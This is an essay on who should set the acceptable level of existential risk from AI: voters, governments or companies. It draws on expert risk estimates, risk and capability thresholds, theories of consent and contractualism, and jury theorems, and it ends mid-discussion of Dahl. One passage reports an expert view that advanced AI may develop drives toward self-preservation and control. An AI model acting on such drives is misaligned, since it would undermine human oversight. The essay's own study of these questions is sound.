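# Who should decide the acceptable level of existential risk from AI: voters, national governments or companies

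## What it means to set an acceptable level of existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of that, and each law or company defines how large the harm must be. People most often discuss both risks in connection with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly decide for themselves when to train a larger model and when to release it, under laws that seldom state an acceptable probability of harm.

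Every decision about whether to proceed with AI that could cause an existential catastrophe implies an acceptable level of risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the decision-maker would still go ahead. Usually nobody writes the figure down. Whether voters, national governments or companies should set it depends partly on what kind of figure it is.

### An estimate and a tolerance

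Evidence can, at least in principle, help estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but no experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable. That depends on what people think the benefits of AI are worth, how they weigh an irreversible loss, and whether they count future generations. Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is but disagree on how much risk to accept, or the reverse.

In the blog post *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. Someone who cares more about curing disease or staying ahead of a rival country than about gaining this knowledge might name a different figure.

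Some readers mistook the 2% risk that Aaronson would accept for a forecast. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought doom so unlikely, Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that he had made no forecast. He then gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Using the same number for both probably added to the confusion. A commenter on Aaronson's first post had argued that no reasonable estimate of doom could fall below about 30%. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and Aaronson's tolerance has to oppose going ahead, whereas Aaronson favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

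### How far apart the estimates lie

The largest set of estimates of existential risk from AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The estimates cover more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the survey's 2023 question for a Harvard audience, quotes the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in 2023 had been 5%. Just over half of the respondents in the fourth round gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

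Well-known individuals spread out further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects two of the most cited figures: 20% from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio in 2023, for AI turning out catastrophic, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher ones: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. At the extremes, Field (2025), in *Why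 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sets the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% against the view of Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, that the probability is effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for a person's estimate.)

These estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years. Irving gave no date, Williams assumed neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, and the event Amodei described could fall well short of extinction.

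The surveys have faults of their own. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about a tenth, and its researchers suspect that staff at frontier developers are under-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection effects and sensitivity to wording among the known biases of expert surveys. The AI Impacts results on timing show the effect of wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The answers on extinction look steadier, though wording alone still changed the median by a factor of two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method reports that four differently worded questions in 2023 produced three medians of 5% and one of 10%.

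Some of the disagreement would remain however carefully the questions were worded. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and thinks talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The sample was small, with a 10% response rate, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship to which Field belonged. But the split explains why averaging experts' estimates is unsatisfying, because an average of 1% and 50% represents neither group's view. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% named out-of-control AI as their greatest concern. We can't infer much from this about how likely they think extinction is, because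 a researcher can give it a 10% chance while worrying more about something nearer.

Setting a limit on existential risk settles very little unless the rule also specifies whose estimate of the risk counts. If the limit were 2%, development would have to stop under the median respondent's estimate but could continue under LeCun's.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is an acceptable level of risk written down as a rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Other industries have long used such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the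 risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, if spread evenly across the years, exposes each living person to roughly a 1% chance of death a year. That is about a hundred times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable, and it does not count the loss of future generations. The comparison is only as reliable as the 10% figure, which rests on one person's judgement, whereas a reactor estimate can draw on engineering models and operating records.

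A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once an AI model has it, such as the ability to give a novice usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Setting one doesn't require specifying a probability of catastrophe. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit.

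Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they refer directly to harm, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Past incidents provide little data for these estimates, and no one party has all the information needed. Companies know their models and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on hostile groups and on society's weak points.

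Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. A company or regulator first states the risk it will tolerate, for instance that a model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by no more than a given amount. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI's help to the harm, and estimate how capable the AI would have to be to push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test whether the AI has reached it. Because the risk estimates are so weak, Koessler and colleagues want the numerical limit to inform the threshold without dictating it. Without any numerical limit, though, a company can easily tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without knowing it.

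The paper firmly holds that regulators should ideally set the limit, and companies only if regulators do not, because the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. A company that profits from a release has a strong incentive to declare the estimated risk acceptable after seeing it, so somebody else should set the limit beforehand. This is a good argument about incentives, but the paper gives much less support for its claim that regulators also have more legitimacy. That claim is also hard to square with the paper's own observation that frontier developers sell worldwide and the harm could occur anywhere, since a regulator answers to only one country or, in the European case, one bloc.

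Regulators would also have no obvious limit to adopt from other fields. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, a hundred-thousandfold difference. The Dutch nuclear authority tightens its limit with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Its formula, extended to eight billion deaths, would permit a yearly probability of about 1.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. Nobody designed the rule for that case, and no one could demonstrate compliance with it, but the result gives some idea of how far a 2% tolerance is from ordinary safety regulation.

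### Per release, per year or in total

Suppose a government adopts Aaronson's 2% as the limit for each new model. If every release carries the full 2% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 82% after ten releases and about 49% after 35, so catastrophe is by then slightly more likely than not, even though every release stayed within the limit. Keeping the total risk for all 35 to 2% would require a limit of about 0.06% per release, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

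The calculation makes the strong assumption that the risks of different releases are independent. If one unknown fact about the technology determines whether every release is safe, surviving the first is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk could stay near 2%. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release may rise. The calculation shows that a 2% limit is ambiguous unless it states whether it covers each release or all of them together, though it isn't a forecast of the total risk. Aaronson's parameter describes a risk accepted once for the whole enterprise, while a limit for each release would allow a company to accept that risk again every few months.

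It also matters whether the limit applies to each company or to the whole industry. If five companies each made seven releases under the 2% rule, each could truthfully report a total risk of about 13% from its own models, while the public faced a combined risk of 51%.

Rules in established industries specify how risk is measured and which hazards count toward the limit. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might suit the business calendar, but they note that a biological weapon can take years to develop, so the harm would fall outside that period. They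 also note that if each company is responsible only for the risk it adds to what is expected from competitors' models, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Whether such numbers can govern anything

Many people think there is no sound basis for setting an acceptable level of existential risk. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal article, two long-standing critics of environmental catastrophism said they were sceptical of talk about p(doom) and of the mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They claim no expertise in AI, but they object to the method. One of their examples is a 2025 RAND study of extinction scenarios. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, yet found it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. They ask why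 an AI with that much hidden industry could not build more warheads. They would rather have governments concentrate on plausible catastrophes, such as people using AI for terrible ends.

Some forecasters seem to doubt their own estimates. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he had reached his 2% estimate by taking the geometric mean of what his most worried friends would consider sane (about 50%) and what everyone else would (about 0.1%), which is about 2.2%.

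Decision-makers who refuse to state an acceptable level of risk still accept one. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to train or deploy a model, and society is already living with the levels they choose implicitly. Banning AI also means accepting some risk, because it leaves in place whatever dangers AI might have reduced. Aaronson cites nuclear power as a warning, where he says campaigners against reactors drove up costs and pushed the world towards fossil fuels. Someone must still decide how large a chance is too large if the focus moves from extinction to lesser catastrophes, as the Breakthrough writers prefer.

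The reply succeeds, I would say, were this a contest over whether a level exists.

Setting an acceptable level of existential risk does not mean that anyone can measure the risk, and a bad number can do harm, because a company facing a numerical limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) concede that estimates for novel catastrophes may span a very broad plausible range and give no clear threshold. They recommend setting wide margins of safety and having many different parties deliberate over the limits.

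Even when credible estimates of a risk differ, an activity should stop if all of them exceed the tolerance and can go ahead if all of them fall below it. For most decisions about frontier AI, some estimates will be above the tolerance and others below, because they range from almost nothing to 99%. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, so whoever assigns that burden in effect sets the acceptable level of risk.

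### The three candidates

Voters could set the level directly in a referendum, or through a panel of citizens chosen by lot. National governments could set it through legislatures and regulators, and could bind one another by treaty. Companies currently set it by default whenever they release a model.

Voters, governments and companies should each be judged separately on their legitimacy, meaning their right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, and on whether they have the knowledge, incentives and judgement to decide well. A company could choose the level of risk that most people would endorse after long reflection and still have had no right to choose it for them, while an electorate with every right to choose could decide badly because a film had frightened it. In response to the question of who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release their models, Aaronson asked who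 gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars and radio. That precedent has some force for ordinary upheaval, but much less for a product whose own makers put the chance of human extinction above 10% and which endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

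## Moral arguments about risk imposed without consent

Many critics of AI companies object less to the size of the risk than to the fact that nobody asked the people who bear it. In February 2026, the Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, as saying that about six people were determining the future of eight billion without their consent. According to Harris, the heads of the leading companies see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet.

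In 2016, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because in other people's place he would wonder why a few strangers got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never did this, as Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers go further and consider it impermissible to build superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole.

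### The taxi driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse. Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who at the time of writing had to decide whether to release GPT-5, and finds three differences. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, both in the good it might do and in the eight billion lives it might end. Finally, the driver asks the people he would put at risk, which Altman does not do. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

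The difference in stakes supports his argument less clearly. Jumping the bridge gains only five minutes, so it is a bad bargain whether or not the driver asks, and the example can't show how much of the wrong lies in not asking. A better test is a bargain that many people might accept. Suppose a company, without asking anyone, releases an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of giving people, on average, ten more years of healthy life and twice their present income.

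A company can't defend taking a risk by pointing out that no harm followed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but we can infer little from that about whether the decision was responsible. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a single heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would say that she had therefore acted rightly.

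### Individual consent and the veto

The idea that people must agree to a danger before someone exposes them to it comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it, and her refusal affects hardly anyone else.

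Hansson argues that informed consent does not work for projects that affect many people at once, and Häggström accepts the argument. If everyone has a veto, almost every large project stops. If they don't, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Vetoes over small risks cause the same problem. Hansson observes that you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, until we had created "a society of stalemates".

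A universal veto would stop the company with the 1% system. It would also stop a company whose system had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of killing everyone, a risk Häggström considers hardly worth worrying about. He thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since events as minor as a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo helped start the First World War.

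Limiting the veto to serious risks requires someone to decide which risks are serious, and a theory of individual rights gives little help with that. Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that he saw no principled answer within a tradition that counts the theft of a single penny as a violation. So consent can't replace an acceptable level of risk, because we need to know that level before we know when to ask for consent.

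### Whether using AI counts as consent

Defenders of the companies could answer that people have already consented to the risk, since hundreds of millions choose to use AI products and many pay for them. In the Daily Maverick, Sidley describes the general view that companies build products, citizens decide whether they are worth the price, and governments step in only against plain harms such as poisons. He rejects this view for AI because people can't trace how a system has influenced their beliefs.

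A simpler objection to extinction risk is that a customer can consent only for herself, while extinction would also kill people who have never used a chatbot. Even her own consent falls well short of the medical standard. Nobody explained the risk to her when she signed up, and Harris doubts that most people know what the heads of the companies believe about it. She agreed to use one product, not to the more powerful models her subscription helps pay for, and she can't avoid the danger by cancelling.

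Heavy use of AI products is weak evidence that people even approve of the risk, let alone consent to it, because cancelling makes no difference to the danger. Someone who thinks a 1% risk of extinction is outrageous still has good reason to use the product, since she would face the same risk without it and lose the benefit. Sales figures do show that people value what AI does for them. That matters when weighing the benefits, and a ban would take away something these people want.

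### Collective consent

Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense is the wrong standard, but that companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". He says they would need it even if nobody feared extinction, because their success would upend the labour market and much of the rest of society. Such consent, in his view, requires election campaigns centred on AI risk and an electorate that understands the subject, and he says neither exists at present.

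This is a sensible standard, but it is no longer consent in the original sense. Under majority rule, the losing side bears the 1% risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson said we shouldn't call that informed consent. The losers may still have a duty to accept the result, but that duty has to come from the authority of the procedure. Häggström also leaves open who should get to vote. The leading companies are in the United States, and most of the people they might kill have no vote there. He wants strict American regulation first and binding international agreements soon after, which would protect people elsewhere without asking them.

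### What people would agree to

If it is impossible to ask everyone for consent, it may be enough that everyone would agree under fair conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will occupy in it or how likely each position is. Rawls thought they would choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi instead let them assume an equal chance of being anyone, in which case they would choose the rules that give the highest average well-being.

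The 1% gamble easily passes Harsanyi's test. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces expected life by 0.4 years, or about five months, and the system offers a gain of ten years. Rawls's test seems more likely to rule out the gamble, since the worst outcome is that everybody dies. But in the world without the system, some children already die early of poverty and disease, and it's not obvious that their position is any better.

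Whether hypothetical people would consent to a risk depends on which rule for handling risk they use, and Hansson argues that nobody has shown that people with different rules would reach agreement. If they agree only because a philosopher has given them all the same rule, then the rule justifies the gamble and the agreement adds nothing. Hypothetical consent is also convenient for whoever wants to proceed, because a company could conclude, without asking anyone, that everyone would have agreed.

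### A fair exchange of risks and benefits

In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. In standard risk analysis, a large enough total benefit can, so a gain to one person can justify a danger to another. Hansson rejects that. He also rejects the opposite extreme, under which each risk must be outweighed by a benefit to the person who bears it, because this would end car traffic, which puts people at risk from strangers' journeys that bring them no benefit.

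A stranger's driving puts me at risk, but I benefit from a system that lets us both drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, you might live near a factory that makes goods I buy, while I live near one that makes goods you buy. But a system could benefit everyone and still leave a lower class doing nearly all the dangerous work, only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of fairness, that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this proposal preliminary.

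Under this rule, the average gain from the 1% system isn't enough. A shareholder in California and a subsistence farmer in Malawi would run the same risk of death. If the shareholder gets a fortune and the farmer gets a few cheap medicines, she would still have a valid objection, even though she might be slightly better off overall. Before the release, the company would have to show that the treatments and income will reach people like her, but at that stage it can only promise that they will. Since the rule applies to the whole system of risk-taking, the company would also have to count the risks of later models.

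Hansson's rule seems to me the most useful of the substitutes for consent in the case of AI, because it requires the developer to defend exposing a particular person to the risk, whereas risk analysis, as he notes, defends the risk itself. He doesn't say who should decide whether the exchange is fair.

### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed most fully, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by comparing people's complaints one at a time, never adding them together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) illustrates this with Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. He must be rescued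 however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's annoyance compares with his pain.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On the *ex post* view, it depends on what will happen to whoever ends up worst off. Steuwer explains the difference with cases from Michael Otsuka. A government can stop a deadly comet in one of two ways. In the first, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The second will spread dust over forty million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has an unknown genetic weakness. Each Californian faces only a one in forty million chance of death, so on the usual *ex ante* view Johnson has the strongest complaint and the government should spread the dust. Most people think that is wrong, because somebody will certainly die.

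Steuwer gets the intuitive answer by treating the Californian with the fatal gene as a definite person who already faces certain death, even though nobody can name her. He doesn't extend this to a case where a giant roulette wheel picks the victim by chance, because then no one is doomed beforehand. An *ex post* contractualist would protect the wheel's victim too. In another case, forty million guns each have an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, and Steuwer thinks *ex post* contractualists should reduce the worst-off person's complaint to reflect that probability.

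If the 1% risk strikes people independently, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly die, and on the *ex post* view each victim has a full complaint against being killed. If the risk is instead of extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does. Even the worst-off person then has only a 1% chance of dying, so her complaint is a hundredth as strong, and the *ex post* view gives the same result as the *ex ante* one. If the benefits reach everybody, nobody has much of a complaint under either view.

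Strangely, *ex post* contractualists would object more to losing one person in a hundred for certain than to a 1% chance of losing everyone, although the expected number of deaths is the same and only extinction leaves no survivors and no future. This is because the end of humanity as such isn't a loss to any particular person beyond her own death and the deaths of those she loves. Steuwer's view doesn't avoid this result either, because the gene determines who is sure to die, whereas the 1% chance reflects uncertainty about whether there will be any victims at all.

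Contractualists face problems whether they judge risks by actual or expected outcomes, even when the risks are ordinary. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma: complaints based on actual outcomes would condemn most public policy, while complaints based on expected outcomes make contractualism hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that judging by expected outcomes has implications contractualists could not accept. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On that view, an AI company would owe people a justification for making them live under the threat of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never came.

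Compensation usually makes imposed risks easier to defend. Drivers, for example, carry insurance that pays the people they injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, can't explain why victims should receive a reasonable amount. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so the question hardly arises there.

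Contractualists have another way to object to the company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, a person can reject a principle because of how it treats her as well as how it affects her welfare. She could say that a principle allowing strangers to risk her life on terms they choose treats her life as theirs to dispose of, however good the terms. This comes closest to what Harris and Häggström object to. It doesn't settle how much being treated this way matters compared with ten more years of life, and it applies equally to a government that has no authority over the people it endangers.

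### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and they can't consent to the risk. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) examined a similar argument against altering genes that children inherit. He found the debate over the presumed consent of future people confused, and concluded that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. The confusion is worse with extinction, because the people whose consent was missing would never exist, so a company that caused it would not have overridden any refusal of theirs.

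Some philosophers conclude that the loss should not be framed in terms of consent. Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom argued that killing everyone is so bad partly because it prevents all the lives that could have followed. Häggström reports Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people on Earth. With that estimate, the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction is 100 trillion lives, compared with 80 million if we count only people alive today. By these figures, almost no benefit to the present generation could justify the risk. Critics object to treating people who may never exist as victims, and the figures depend on guesses about how long humanity would otherwise last. Häggström has some sympathy with the argument but now thinks it is an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

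He is probably right about a risk as high as 20%. If the risk were 1% and everyone stood to benefit greatly, people alive today could reasonably think it worth taking for themselves, so the claims of future people may well decide whether it is acceptable. Some existential catastrophes would not cause extinction. If AI left humanity alive but permanently powerless, later generations would exist and have to live with the result. Children alive today are in a similar position, since they have no vote on the decision and would live with it longest.

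### The people AI might save

Forgoing AI also exposes people to dangers they never accepted. The most immediate case is a patient with a fatal disease who will die if a company withholds its AI system, and who never consented to that risk. Hansson concedes that actual consent helps little when every option carries some risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer.

Contractualists have particular difficulty with the patient who faces certain death without the system, while each healthy person faces a 1% chance of death with it. If we compare complaints one at a time, hers is the strongest, so contractualism could require the company to risk eight billion lives for the sake of a single patient. Hardly anyone would accept that. Parfit thought contractualists should let people combine their complaints, which would deal with the problem but give up much of what distinguishes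 contractualism from utilitarianism.

Under Scanlon's principle of rescue, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when we can do so at slight or even moderate sacrifice to ourselves. This would support the patient if the company alone bore the sacrifice, but it would be making other people share it. Contractualists can also argue that it matters who brings a harm about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider torture morally far worse than the same injuries from a lightning strike. The disease is like the lightning, whereas the company would be the cause of the extinction. Utilitarians answer that torture seems worse because the torturer is so lacking in benevolence, which is not true of a developer who sincerely hopes to cure disease.

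The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it gives the company a reason to hold back, though I doubt that reason is sufficient when millions of people would be left unsaved. In practice, the choice is often between releasing a system now and releasing a safer one later. During a delay, patients die whom the system could have saved, but the risk to everyone else falls. Bostrom has tried to calculate this trade-off for people now alive. Neither group has consented to the harm it could suffer, and neither has an obvious right to decide for the other.

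## Political arguments for and against a majority vote

Democracies decide on war and taxation by majority vote, mostly through elected representatives, without requiring the consent of everyone affected. One argument for deciding the acceptable level of existential risk from AI the same way is that people are equals and should have an equal say in what endangers them all. Another is that large groups judge better than small ones. Someone can accept the first argument and still expect voters to get the answer wrong.

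### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on what he calls public equality. As Rost summarises it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise as equal treatment. A closed committee might give everyone's interests equal weight when it sets a level of risk, but people outside the committee would have to trust that it had done so, whereas they can count the votes in an election.

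The argument is especially strong for extinction because one level of risk applies to everybody. People who disagree about how to invest their savings can each take a different risk, but whoever chooses the risk of extinction chooses it for everybody else. Each person's life is at stake, and those lives count equally, whether the person is a chief executive or a bus driver.

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. They think it is plainly undemocratic for a few people at a few companies to pursue AGI on their own, and they want the public to decide whether anyone should build it at all. They don't think it is enough for companies to consult the public, because the companies would still control the agenda and decide where comments are welcome.

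Equality alone doesn't justify majority rule, though, because other rules also treat people equally. One is to have everyone write down a preferred level of risk and draw one slip at random, which might hand the decision to the most reckless person in the country. Another is to let anyone block the decision. Majority rule differs because it favours no outcome in advance, since people who want AI development to go ahead need as many votes as people who want it to stop.

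### Whether many voters judge well

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to majority votes between two options and relies on simple assumptions about how competent and independent the voters are.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of that is the sum of C(101, *k*) × 0.55<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.45<sup>101−*k*</sup> for every *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. The total is about 84%. With 1,001 such voters, it exceeds 99.9%.

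If each voter instead has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. So the theorem supports majority voting only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody can check whether that holds for judgments about extinction from AI. Voters who misjudge a school budget can see the results and correct themselves, but no electorate has experienced an AI catastrophe.

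The theorem's other assumptions also fit AI risk poorly. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, its main metaphysical assumption is that one of the two options is objectively correct. That may hold for whether a particular model will escape human control, but it is much more doubtful for whether a 0.1% chance of extinction is worth taking, since that question depends on what people value and has more than two possible answers. The theorem therefore supports, at most, asking voters to estimate the risk, and this is where experts have the best claim to know more.

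The independence assumption fails too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated", and in the case of AI, voters watch the same films and hear from the same few scientists and company executives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this shared information is misleading, and that each voter has a 64% chance of being right if it is sound and a 34% chance if it is misleading. The average voter is still right 55% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 70% of the time, compared with 84% if they were independent. An electorate of a hundred million does hardly any better, because a majority of either size is almost always wrong when the information is misleading. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

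Educating voters doesn't fully solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann find a basic tension between competence and independence. People become more competent by studying the evidence, but if they all study the same evidence, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Another argument for letting voters decide is that they are diverse. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, take this argument from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. She built on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found, in theory and in computer simulations, that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. Landemore concludes that inclusive democracies will on average choose better than even a wise few. But people can pool their methods only if they agree on what would count as a better answer, and someone who would accept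 a 2% risk to cure every disease does not agree on that with someone who would accept none. The argument works better as a reason to widen the group that estimates the risk. Cremer and Kemp also want this, and complain that most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

### What a vote on the level would select

Suppose five voters must choose a limit on existential risk. The highest probabilities they would accept are 0, one in a million, 0.1%, 2% and 10%. Each prefers limits closer to their own, since a lower limit would mean losing benefits they want and a higher one would mean more danger than they will tolerate.

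If five voters accept risks of 0, one in a million, 0.1%, 2% and 10%, majority rule selects the median, 0.1%. The three voters who accept at least 0.1% would vote down any lower level, and the three who accept at most 0.1% would vote down any higher one. Two of the five then live with more risk than they accept, and the one who accepts one in a million lives with a thousand times that risk.

The average of the five figures is about 2.4%, a higher risk than four of the five voters accept. Averaging also gives voters a reason to exaggerate. If the voter at 10% claims to accept 50%, the average rises to about 10.4%, while the median does not change. This is a strong practical reason to prefer a vote to an average when opinions differ by factors of thousands.

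The median's corresponding fault is that it does not reflect how strongly people feel. The result would still be 0.1% even if the three voters at the upper end wanted AI mainly for convenience and the two at the lower end thought gambling with extinction was monstrous.

### Dahl on rule by experts

Nuclear weapons raised the question of who should decide on a risk to everyone long before AI did. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) examined the claim that experts should make such decisions. He used the word guardianship for rule by a qualified few on behalf of everyone else, an idea he traced to Plato. He chose nuclear policy because it offers the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complex and none has larger possible consequences.

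Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge, and the virtue to use both for the common good. Nuclear strategists had no special claim to moral understanding. In 1983, America's Catholic bishops condemned starting a nuclear war under any circumstances, but were less precise about how much risk of one deterrence could justify. Dahl thought that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how people value the possible outcomes, how likely each is, and whether they care more about reaching the best one or avoiding the worst.

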